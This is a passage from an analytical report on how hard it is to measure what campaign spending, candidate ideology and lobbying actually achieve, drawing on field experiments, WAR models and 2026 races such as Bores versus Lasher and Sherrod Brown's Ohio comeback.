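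The researchers then tested whether each county's results shifted towards the party that had aired more adverts there. In presidential races, airing 100 more adverts than the opponent raised a candidate's vote share by 0.018 points. A simple comparison of all counties gave 0.158 points, almost nine times as much, partly because campaigns may advertise more where they expect to do well.

Television adverts mattered more in races for lower offices. The same advertising lead added 0.038 points in a Senate race, 0.084 in a House race and 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. Voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so an advert can tell them more. The adverts did not consistently change which party's supporters turned out, and adverts for one office had little effect on other races. Sides and colleagues therefore conclude that the adverts worked mainly by persuading voters.

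Sides and colleagues estimate that a Senate candidate who spends $2 million more than the opponent on television gains about 10,000 votes, roughly Scott's margin in Florida. This conflicts with Kalla and Broockman's best guess of zero, but it is consistent with the experiments behind that guess. Sides and colleagues estimate that a lead of 1,000 adverts in a Senate race adds about 0.4 points, well within the confidence intervals of both late television experiments. The studies also agree on timing, because Sides and colleagues found that summer adverts had no effect on the result, while those aired in September and October did.

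The border comparison could still mislead if something else, such as local canvassing or online adverts, differed between the two counties in the same year. The researchers checked whether future advertising appeared to affect present results, which would have been a sign of confounding, and generally found that it didn't. They also found no sign that presidential candidates' local offices explained the effect. These checks make the estimates credible, but they cover only some possible sources of error.

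### Without a random draw

Online adverts are harder to evaluate because the platform chooses who sees them. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether statistical adjustment can correct for that choice. They took 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook and tried to reproduce the results without the random comparison, by comparing people who saw the adverts with similar people who didn't. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, far more than an outside evaluator would have.

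The adjusted comparisons were badly wrong. For the outcomes closest to a purchase, the typical advert raised the rate at which people acted by 6%, but the typical estimate of the increase was off by 62 percentage points. For the earliest signs of interest, the typical increase was 28% and the typical error was 115 points. Gordon and colleagues suspect that such methods won't work until platforms also record details of the auctions that decide who sees which advert.

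This doesn't discredit the border comparison, because television stations broadcast to a whole market and can't target the viewers most likely to respond, and campaigns have little reason to plan a market's advertising around the rural counties at its edge. But if a contractor credits a social media campaign with votes because people who saw the adverts voted more often for the client, more data about those people is unlikely to make the claim credible.

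### Proving that the money was well spent

Even with random assignment, showing that a campaign was worth its cost is much harder than showing that it had an effect. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 retail and financial advertising experiments, which cost $2.8 million in total. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of their paper, they calculate what each experiment could have detected. Ten could reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect, and three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to do so.

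The retail example from the start of this report shows why. The adverts cost 14 cents per customer, and the shop earns 50 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales, so it needs 28 cents of extra sales per customer to break even and 35 cents for a 25% return. If the true effect is 35 cents, the shop has to distinguish it from zero to show that the adverts had any effect, but from 28 cents to show that they made money. The second difference is one-fifth as large, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people.

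With a standard deviation of $75, the sample size formula gives 18 million customers per group. Even distinguishing a 50% return from breaking even takes 4.5 million per group. Over a two-week campaign, two groups of that size add up to 18 million person-weeks (a person-week is one customer observed for one week). Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks.

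Suppose a party spends $1 per voter on adverts. If the adverts win one vote for every $200, they raise the party's share by 0.5 percentage points. At $250 per vote, they raise it by 0.4 points. If canvassing wins votes at $225 each, the party needs to detect this 0.1-point difference to know which method is cheaper. Before any adjustment for earlier opinions, that takes about 3.9 million people in each group, or 7.8 million altogether, nearly as many as the 8.2 million who voted in Florida's 2018 Senate race. The calculation also assumes that the party could see how each person voted.

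## Judging what decided an election

Field experiments compare many people or places, but an election produces one result, and nobody can rerun it without one side's adverts. Other things also change from one election to the next, and several of them may shift the vote by more than the winner's margin.

In the American midterms of November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. NPR's *6 takeaways from Democrats' big wave on election night* (2026) reports that 62% of voters disapproved of President Trump and that two-thirds thought his policies had made the economy worse. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. A Democrat who won by one point might have lost without the war in Iran, without high petrol prices, against a better opponent, or without the last week's leaflets. If each of these factors was worth more than a point, each decided the election, and the competing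 claims of credit for the win are all correct. Asking how many votes a strategy added is more useful, but the result alone is very weak evidence about that.

### What one win is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks a strategy is equally likely to be good or useless. A good strategy would raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, and a useless one would leave it at 50%. The candidate wins. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the strategy is good:

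**0.5 × 0.53 / (0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 51.5%**

A loss would have lowered the evaluator's confidence that the strategy is good to 48.5%. Even if it is good, the evaluator would typically need about 1,600 independent races to become 95% sure of that. The House of Representatives has 435 seats, most of them safe, and its races aren't independent, because a national swing moves them all together.

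The size of a win is slightly more informative than the win alone. Suppose a good strategy adds 1 point to a candidate's margin, forecasts of the margin have a typical error of 5 points, and the candidate beats the forecast by 4 points. The probability that the strategy is good then rises to about 53.5%.

That calculation assumes an unbiased forecast, but the 2026 forecasts were biased. The political scientist Bonica (2026) reports in *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates* that every forecaster underestimated the Democratic wave. Bonica's own model projected 249 Democratic House seats when the party was on track for about 258, and the other major forecasts missed by 16 to 26 seats. Comparing results with any of these forecasts would have made ordinary Democratic campaigns look far better than they were and ordinary Republican campaigns far worse.

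Comparing expensive campaigns with cheap ones doesn't help much either, because donors don't choose races at random. Donors who want access to the winner give to candidates in safe seats, so money looks effective. Money looks useless when parties that want a majority spend it where the race is close or their candidate is in trouble. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned group, spent more than $558 million in the 2026 cycle and lost all five of its top races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Those losses wouldn't be surprising even if its adverts worked, because such groups spend most where their side is at risk.

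### Lasher against Bores

In June 2026, Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, chose a candidate to succeed Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring from a very safe seat. One contender, the state assemblyman Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. Leading the Future, which supports light regulation of AI, spent more than $8 million against him. It is a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), and its donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

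Alex Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. With 87% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

Super PACs also spent heavily in support of Bores, but published totals differ, mostly because they count different groups. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used Federal Election Commission (FEC) records to count $21.3 million spent for and against Bores by two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Public First is backed by the AI company Anthropic and wants stricter rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Leading the Future's attacks at $8.1 million, which leaves about $13.2 million for Public First. That fits Transformer's figure of more than $13 million for Public First's Jobs and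 Democracy PAC.

Transformer's total of more than $19 million for Bores also includes $3.3 million from a committee funded by a crypto executive and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and others. The figure in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers spending by both sides, including those independent committees. Stan and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* give about $15 million for Public First alone. The extra $2 million or so may be spending that the group counts but doesn't have to report as spending on the race.

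The filings also suggest that much of the money was spent late. In an FEC *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) dated 10 June, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending $3.9 million on the race so far. If its final total was more than $13 million, it spent about $9 million of that in the last two weeks. Leading the Future also spent late. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.2 million spent against Bores, about half the final amount.

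People who followed the race explain the result in at least four ways, and more than one of them could be true.

| Account | What supports it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks defeated Bores | Bores lost after $8 million of hostile adverts | Leaving random precincts off the attack mailings and comparing the votes |
| The attacks helped Bores | Bores rose from single digits to 35% | Frequent polls and donation records from before and after the attacks began |
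| Lasher would have won anyway | Lasher was the early favourite, with strong endorsements and other money | Forecasts recorded early, checked against many similar primaries |
| The money for Bores kept the race close | Supporters outspent attackers by more than two to one | Leaving random precincts off the supportive mailings |

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks on Bores caused a backlash. He said Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and came within a few thousand votes of winning. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) had already described the attack as a boost to a candidate who had been far behind, in November 2025, before the result was known.

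Odds on the betting market Kalshi give this account some support. Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. But the other candidates' combined chance fell from 29% to 1% over the same months. Someone had to become Lasher's main rival, and Bores might have done so without the AI industry's involvement.

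Lasher also had plenty of advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler and New York's governor endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million in support, more than Leading the Future spent on its attacks.

Polls don't settle what decided the election. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that a March poll from Public First, which was not a neutral group, had Bores one point ahead of Lasher. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had Bores ahead. Most of the money for Bores seems to have come after that, and Bores still lost by about four points. The late adverts may have done little, or they may have stopped Lasher from pulling further ahead.

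The average cost per vote is not useful in a race like this. Earlier research estimated that television advertising costs $200 per vote. At that rate, the two sides' $27 million would have moved 135,000 votes. But if four percentage points came to a few thousand votes, only around 100,000 people voted, so extra money must have won far fewer votes than that rate implies.

The first two accounts in the table can both be true because they answer different questions. The first is about what would have happened if the attack adverts had persuaded nobody. The second is about what would have happened if Leading the Future had stayed out, in which case Bores would have gone without the press coverage and probably much of the $19 million. The adverts could have lost Bores some votes while the decision to attack won him more. Even a perfect experiment on the leaflets would not measure the second effect,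 because people in the holdout precincts would also have read about the fight.

The claim that the attacks cost Bores the seat is the weakest account, because Lasher was the clear favourite before they began. The attacks also didn't produce a winner who opposed AI regulation, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. They may still have frightened politicians elsewhere.

### Forty-one wins out of forty-eight

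A political committee active in dozens of races can report a win rate, which looks like better evidence than a single result. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future in the 2026 cycle won (85%), with two of its races still uncalled, while 10 of the 17 backed by Public First won (59%).

The win records of AI committees mostly reflect which candidates they chose. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and Rogelberg notes that AI committees usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. An evaluator should compare a committee's wins with the number expected without its help, which is the sum of its candidates' chances of winning before it spent anything.

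Suppose 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight were in toss-ups. The expected number of wins is 40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8, so 41 would be slightly below expectation. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 1.8 wins. If the committee's money raised each toss-up candidate's chance from 50% to 53%, it would add 0.24 of a win on average, too little to notice against that variation.

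The count of wins also depends on whether it stops at the primaries or includes the general election, since a candidate can win the first and lose the second. Early in 2026 the network was already claiming primary victories in three states, according to Fox News. The winners it counted included Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and candidates in Texas who had either won or only reached a runoff. It then backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, both of whom already had Trump's endorsement, which can decide a Republican primary by itself. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Buckhout and Flint both lost in November despite more than $500,000 each from the network.

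Some wins are too large to be the result of adverts. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes a Montana Republican primary that a candidate won by 30 points after a super PAC backed by OpenAI's co-founder spent $877,000 on adverts, which the loser blamed for the defeat. The adverts could have changed the result only if they made at least 15% of voters switch. That is above the top of the range that Kalla and Broockman's experiments suggest for contact in primaries.

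A win rate also gives a cheap race the same weight as an expensive one. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, including the $8 million against Bores, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so their records are very little evidence of whether they can win such races.

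Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. This was the largest bet on a competitive general election. Lower figures for the race leave out some of the spending. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

Graham's defeat is poor evidence that the adverts failed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future got involved in the final weeks, as a seat that had seemed safe looked increasingly at risk. The money arrived because Graham was in trouble, and Republicans were losing all over the country. The result is compatible with the adverts having helped her, since she might have lost by more without them. It is also compatible with their having hurt her, since her opponent was calling her "Data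 Center Darline" and the adverts might have reminded voters of an unpopular industry.

Pro-Israel groups have a similar record. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that 91% of tracked candidates backed by the lobbying group AIPAC and similar committees won (169 of 185). But AIPAC and its affiliates spent close to $30 million on the Democratic Senate primary in Michigan, reportedly the most they have spent on one race, and their candidate lost. Supporters can cite the win rate and critics the Michigan loss, but neither measures how many votes the spending changed.

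### Sherrod Brown loses, then wins

Sherrod Brown had represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years when Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent more than $40 million against him in 2024. Brown lost, and political professionals came to see the race as proof of what crypto money could do. Transformer describes the campaign against Bores as an apparent attempt to copy the one against Brown. Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million against him.

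| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto spending against Brown | More than $40 million | $64 million |
| Brown's position | Sitting senator | Challenger to a sitting senator |
| National conditions | Trump won Ohio by more than 10 points | 62% of voters nationally disapproved of Trump |
| Result | Brown lost | Brown won |

The two results don't show whether the industry's money hurt Brown, helped him or had no effect. The national mood changed far more between the two elections than the industry's spending did. Ohio was one of five states where Democrats gained a Senate seat in 2026 after Trump had won by double digits in 2024, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*. The national swing is therefore a good explanation for Brown's win, whatever effect the adverts had. They could have set him back two points in both races, which might have been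 enough to decide the first but not the second.

The two results refute the strong claim that $64 million is enough to guarantee a candidate's defeat. To estimate how many votes the money changed, an evaluator would need something like the border comparison that Sides and colleagues used for television advertising.

Explanations that make the other side look good have the same weakness. Miller and colleagues credit Brown's success partly to voters' unease about data centres, which Brown made an issue. But Democrats were winning in many places that year, and we can't observe how Brown would have done in Ohio without raising the issue.

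Fairshake itself drew attention to a different race after the 2026 election. It had spent more than $11.9 million on Pete Ricketts, a sitting Republican senator in Nebraska, who won easily. Its spokesperson said the group was proud to have helped. If organisations choose which races to talk about after seeing the results, their examples will look impressive even if their spending has no effect.

### Wins above replacement

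Analysts can judge individual candidates more systematically with wins above replacement (WAR), a measure borrowed from baseball. It is the gap between a candidate's result and the result a statistical model predicts for an ordinary candidate in the same race. That prediction is an estimate of the counterfactual, Y₀, so the score is only as accurate as the model.

Split Ticket's *Deconstructing WAR* explains how one group of election analysts calculates it. Their model starts from the difference between a House candidate's margin and the same party's presidential margin in that district:

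**WAR = (House margin − presidential margin) − difference the model expects**

In 2024 the model predicted that incumbents would run about three points ahead of their party's presidential candidate. A Democratic incumbent who won by four points in a district that Kamala Harris won by three ran only one point ahead of her, two fewer than predicted, and so scores −2. The model also accounts for voters who switch parties for president first and for Congress later. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, ran eight points ahead of Harris, but his district had swung about 22 points towards Trump since 2020. The model therefore predicted that he would run about nine points ahead of her, and he scores about −1. Adjustments for money and demographics usually change the score by less than a point.

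Everything the model leaves out ends up in the score, including scandals, luck and the quality of the opponent. Morris and Rieke, who publish a rival model for the newsletter Strength In Numbers, object that treating the leftover as one candidate's skill implies that the other candidate is correspondingly bad. Their model estimates each candidate's skill separately. It compares the candidate with thousands of simulated replacements from the same party, each with randomly drawn experience, fundraising and skill, and reports a range of uncertainty for each score.

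Morris and Rieke add a second measure, the change in the party's chance of winning the seat, which matters to a party trying to win seats. They estimate that a typical Republican would have done 8.6 points better than Lauren Boebert in her Colorado district, but the seat is so safe that this barely changed the party's chance of winning. David Valadao, a California Republican in a competitive seat, was 67 percentage points more likely to win than a typical Republican would have been.

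The two models can differ on whether a candidate did well. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, held her seat by 0.2 points in 2024 while Trump won the district by more than eight. Split Ticket regards this as a poor result for an incumbent. Morris and Rieke's model, which uses only information from before election day, rates her above replacement. Split Ticket argues that a model without the actual presidential result can't separate a candidate's strength from a good year for the party. But Morris and Rieke's model has the advantage that it can rate candidates before an election.

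In *The WAR war and the electoral benefits of running more moderate candidates*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends using such scores but not taking them too seriously. A baseball player's yearly score is based on more than 100 games, while a politician faces at most one general election every two years. If luck and other unmodelled factors typically move a result by 5 points, the score from one election is uncertain by about that much. Morris and Rieke's data start in 2000, so they cover at most 13 elections for any politician. Averaging all 13 would still leave a standard error of about 1.4 points, even if the politician's skill never changed.

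### Do moderates win more votes?

WAR became prominent partly because Democrats used it to argue about strategy. If moderate candidates get higher scores, perhaps the party should nominate more of them. Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* found that moderate groups in Congress did better than their more ideological colleagues in every election from 2018 to 2024. In 2018, members of the Blue Dogs, a group of moderate House Democrats, ran five points ahead of members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, relative to the model's predictions.

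The New York Times later published an editorial that used 2024 results to make a similar case. Morris and Bonica attacked its methods, particularly its decision to count candidates with no money and no real campaign as "nonmoderates". Lakshya Jain of Split Ticket tried to correct for this in The Argument's *We checked The NYT's data. Moderates still win* by comparing Democrats supported by moderate groups with those supported by progressive groups. Jain found that the moderates had margins nearly four points better.

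Morris estimates in *Moderation is not a silver bullet* that moderation could have added 1 to 1.5 points to a Democrat's vote share in 2024 and about 10% to their chance of winning. The vote-share estimate is closer to Jain's than it looks, because Jain's four points are on the margin, which is only about two points of vote share.

Academic research gives similar numbers. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) describes a study of state legislative elections from 2000 to 2022 by Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall. Put on the same scale, the estimates are:

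| Source | Comparison | Advantage in vote share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Moderate and progressive Democrats, 2024 | Nearly 2 points |
| Morris | A Democrat who moderates, 2024 | 1 to 1.5 points |
| Gelman | Moderates in both parties | About 2 points in older elections, perhaps 1 now |
| Good Authority | State candidates one standard deviation more moderate | 1.56 points |

The rows use different comparison groups, which could account for some of the remaining gap, because a moderate should have a larger lead over a progressive than over an average party member. Morris and Split Ticket seem to disagree more about whether an advantage of a point or two should drive a party's strategy than about the size of the advantage.

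Analysts also disagree about what causes moderates' advantage. Split Ticket accepts that its correlation between moderation and electoral performance doesn't prove that moderation wins votes. Moderate groups may be good at spotting strong candidates, and Split Ticket says the Blue Dogs' committee consistently endorses people who go on to beat expectations. The result also depends on how an analyst defines a moderate. The correlation disappears among Democrats when Split Ticket uses voting records in Congress instead of membership of moderate groups. Split Ticket distrusts that measure, which rates Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more moderate than the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

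Money is harder to adjust for. Moderates tend to raise more of it, so Morris and Bonica want to compare candidates with similar funds. That makes sense if moderates have more money for reasons unrelated to their moderation, such as being incumbents. But if donors give to them because they are moderate, the adjustment removes part of the effect of being moderate. Gelman points out that a party should still want moderates if they win by attracting donors, though the reason would then be donors' views more than voters'.

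Jain makes a related objection to Morris and Rieke's baseline. If a district's Democrats usually nominate a moderate, the hypothetical replacement will be moderate too, so a moderate candidate will get no credit for being moderate.

Handan-Nader and colleagues deal with confounding best, because they also compared very close primaries won by moderates with those won by extreme candidates. Luck partly decides who wins such a primary, so the comparison resembles a random draw. The extreme nominees did 2 to 5 points worse in the general election. Across all the races studied, however, the effect of ideology was half as large in 2020 as in 2000. Canes-Wrone and Kistner found a similar decline for House challengers between 1980 and 2016, but not for incumbents, about whom voters know more.

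Sample size limits what anyone can learn from a single year. Suppose results vary around a model's predictions by 5 points, and moderates have a true advantage of 1.5 points on the same scale. By the formula for comparing two groups, an 80% chance of detecting the advantage takes:

**2 × 7.84 × 5² / 1.5² ≈ 174 races per group**

Two such groups would use 348 of the 435 House races. A more accurate model would reduce the number needed. Bonica's 2026 forecast missed the Democratic vote share in competitive races by 2.7 points on average, or a standard deviation of about 3.4 if the errors follow a bell curve. With errors of that size, 81 races per group would be enough, but it would be difficult to find 81 competitive races with a clearly moderate Democrat and another 81 with a clearly progressive one.

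A large difference can be detectable even in small groups. Jain found that 20 candidates endorsed by the Blue Dogs scored nearly nine points higher on average than nine endorsed by Justice Democrats, a left-wing group. With a standard deviation of 5 points within each group, the standard error of that difference is about 2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But it could reflect money, charisma or the kinds of district where these candidates run.

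### The same argument after November 2026

After the Democratic wave, progressives and moderates each took the results as support for their own approach. AP's *Democrats' victory was clear. The party's future is not* reports that progressives won Senate races in Michigan and Maine, while more moderate Democrats won in Kansas and South Carolina.

Bonica argues that ideology hardly mattered. Candidates from the Democratic Socialists of America improved on Harris's 2024 vote share by about as much as candidates endorsed by the Blue Dogs. But Bonica also found that younger, more urban and more Hispanic districts swung hardest towards the Democrats, and the figures don't rule out that the socialists ran mostly in such districts. If they did, they should have gained more than the Blue Dogs, and equal gains would suggest that they did worse than a typical Democrat would have.

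Comparing races within a state avoids that problem because the same people vote in every statewide race on the same day. Across ten states, Bonica found that statewide candidates' results differed from their party's combined House vote by an average of 1.3 points. In Texas, James Talarico, whom Bonica considers an exceptionally strong Senate candidate, faced the scandal-hit Republican Ken Paxton. The combined differences between the two candidates moved only about 3% of voters.

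The House vote would be a poor baseline if a popular Senate candidate also won votes for the party's House candidates. DeLuca, Moskowitz and Schneer (2024), in *A Drag on the Ticket?*, estimate that this effect is close to zero after accounting for parties having good or bad candidates for several offices at once. That makes Bonica's comparison more credible. But an average gap of 1.3 points is still consistent with the advantage of 1 to 1.5 points that Morris estimates for moderates.

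Comparing two candidates from the same state appears to support Bonica in Florida but Jain in Michigan. In Florida, David Jolly, a former Republican congressman running for governor as a Democrat, finished only 0.8 points ahead of Angie Nixon, a democratic socialist running for the Senate. In Michigan, the more moderate Jocelyn Benson's winning margin in the governor's race was almost four points larger than the progressive Abdul El-Sayed's in the Senate race, a difference of about two points in vote share. The candidates in each pair were running for different offices against different opponents, so these gaps can't be attributed to ideology alone.

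## Judging lobbying and coalition-building

Many campaigns try to influence what politicians do in office. Lobbying means trying to persuade officials to support or oppose a policy, and coalition-building means bringing together enough allies to get a majority. Both are harder to evaluate than mass persuasion, partly because few people make the decisions.

Suppose a lobbyist visits 50 randomly chosen US senators and leaves the other 50 alone. On an evenly divided issue, the visits would have to raise support by 28 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If party and past votes accounted for three-quarters of the variance in support, 14 points would be enough. That is still seven of the 50 senators visited, and a single vote can decide a close bill.

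Much of the bargaining also happens in private, and opponents respond to it. An opposing lobbyist can visit the same senators the next day, whereas a rival candidate can't tell which voters are in a holdout group. The results also take years. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues for four years. Policy had not changed at all on 58 of them by the end. Lobbying on 62 of them had started before the study's first two-year period and continued after it. A funder who checks after a year will usually find that policy hasn't changed, however good the lobbying is.

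### Asking, comparing and tracing

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews the main ways of studying influence without an experiment. The simplest is to ask lobbyists or expert observers who had influence. Their answers can reflect private conversations that left no record, but they measure reputation rather than actual influence. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. On European trade policy, campaigning organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaigning organisations.

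Baumgartner and colleagues' data can be used to test whether lobbying organisations with a reputation for power succeed more often. *Fortune* magazine used to publish the Power 25, a list of the most powerful lobbying organisations, based on a survey of legislators, their staff, White House aides and lobbyists. The number of these organisations on one side of an issue had almost no correlation with that side's success (−0.03 after two years). But it had a correlation of 0.73 with the side's money, lobbyists and other resources, so the people surveyed may mostly have been judging organisations by their size. Power 25 organisations also opposed each other on 17 issues, which held down their overall success rate.

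Researchers can instead compare the outcome with what each group wanted. This can detect secret influence and doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of who was powerful. But a group may get what it wants because the public or the officials already agreed with it, and different ways of comparing can produce different winners. In an invented example, an environmental group and an industry are fighting over a pollution law that can range from 0 (no limits) to 100 (very strict). The old law was at 20 and the new one is at 40.

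| | Environmental group | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Position it wanted | 100 | 0 |
| Distance from the new law | 60 | 40 |
| Movement since the old law | 20 closer | 20 further away |
| Law if this side had not lobbied | 10 | 60 |
| Effect of its lobbying | 30 closer | 20 closer |

Both sides' lobbying worked, although the industry did better by distance and the environmental group by movement. Only the last row gives the treatment effect, and an evaluator can't observe the row above it. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) uses simulations and European data to confirm that ratings of success depend on whether the researcher considers the policy that would apply if no new decision were made.

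Measuring influence by how close the outcome is to a group's aims also underrates groups with extreme aims. Dür suggests this may be why one analysis of the 1992 climate convention rated the United States as much less influential than the European Union or Japan.

Process-tracing, the most common method in research on the EU, uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps from lobbying to a decision. Cowles used it to argue that a group of leading industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act, which relaunched European integration in the 1980s. The evidence was that the group had access to leaders, its ideas appeared in their decisions and the timing fitted. A detailed history can rule out some rival explanations. But a researcher may conclude that a group had no influence only because records are missing, and interviewees often have reasons to misremember.

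Researchers also disagree about how much influence a group had, even after tracing how a decision was made. In one case, an oil companies' forum stopped a European compensation fund for oil spills and got decisions moved to international bodies, as it had wanted. The researcher concluded that the forum had not been particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential.

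Dür expects process-tracing to underestimate influence and comparisons of policy outcomes with groups' wishes to overestimate it, and therefore recommends combining them. That helps when the methods have different weaknesses, but both can also be wrong in the same way. If officials had already decided on a policy before meeting its supporters to discuss it, the supporters would have had access, good timing and the outcome they wanted, even if their lobbying changed nothing.

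### Does the richer side win?

Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the 64 issues they could compare, and the side with more campaign contributions won on 47%. With 64 issues, the 95% confidence interval around 52% runs from about 40% to 64%, so the richer side could still have a substantial advantage, and the near-even results are weak evidence that money hardly matters.

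Money on one side of an issue also attracts money on the other. The two sides usually had similar resources, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. When the side seeking change was much richer, policy changed on five issues out of 12, about the same rate as across all 98. When the side defending existing policy was much richer, it won on six issues out of seven. Defenders won on about 59% of all issues, and at that rate they would win at least six out of seven by chance about 15% of the time.

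The advantage of having more money was clearer in a statistical model that allowed for government allies and other obstacles. A challenger's chance of changing policy within two years rose from 17% when it was poor relative to its opponents to 32% when it was rich. For defenders, the chance of keeping the existing policy rose from 76% to 94%. After four years, these advantages had weakened or disappeared. The White House seemed to matter more than money. Defenders had an 88% chance of success over two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% when it was. However, presidents may also choose fights they expect to win.

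According to Chicago Reference's description of the book, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Resources could still have a large effect. If half of all challengers had a 17% chance of success and the other half had a 32% chance, the second group would be nearly twice as likely to succeed, yet this difference would explain only 3% of the variation in who succeeded.

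The study also can't show how much earlier lobbying shaped the policies already in place. A group that won a favourable law 30 years ago now only has to defend it. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this research with Gilens and Page's study of more than 2,000 policy questions, which found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries helped predict policy. The two findings are compatible because outspending the other side may add little to a group's chances while policy still tends to match what powerful groups want, whether or not their lobbying is the reason.

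### A meeting, a promise and a vote

A lobbyist's report to a client may mention meetings, promises of support and votes. A meeting shows only access, which gives the lobbyist a chance to persuade. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* points out that access has little value in itself. A politician who promises a vote may have always intended to vote that way. To claim to have changed a vote, the lobbyist needs evidence of how the politician would otherwise have voted.

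Lobbyists may need more from an ally than a vote. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues that a close ally had voted the right way but "did not twist arms" because the ally hoped to raise money from the businesses on the other side.

Simple comparisons of how lobbied and unlobbied politicians vote are confounded because groups often lobby politicians who already agree with them. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) finds that conservative groups are more likely to lobby members of Congress from conservative districts. It estimates only modest effects on votes, using campaign contributions as a proxy for lobbying contacts.

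Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with an experiment on access. In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal American organisation, wanted members of Congress to sign on as cosponsors of a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to request a meeting with about a dozen of its local members. All the prospective attendees had donated to political campaigns, but CREDO Action told only 64 randomly chosen offices this. It told the other 127 that the attendees were constituents.

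| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| At least a chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| At least a deputy chief of staff or legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

People described as donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they were about five times as likely to meet a member of Congress or chief of staff. That comparison rests on eight offices in one group and three in the other, though a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The experiment tested the effect of mentioning donations, not of making them. Some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that CREDO cared more about the bill.

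The experiment could not measure any effect on votes, because Congress never voted on the bill. Nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and several of their offices had never answered the email. Many of the nine would probably have signed on without CREDO's campaign, although CREDO could have presented them all as its results.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists can win support by giving legislators expert information. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who lobbied as a volunteer briefed randomly chosen legislators in person on veterans' bills. A member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other legislators. In three experiments in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter.

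| Experiment | Legislators | Measure of support | Effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, 2016 | 81 | Cosponsoring | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 210 | Tweets | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 206 | Tweets | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Head of a college association, 2018 | 196 | Tweets | 0.0 (0.0) |

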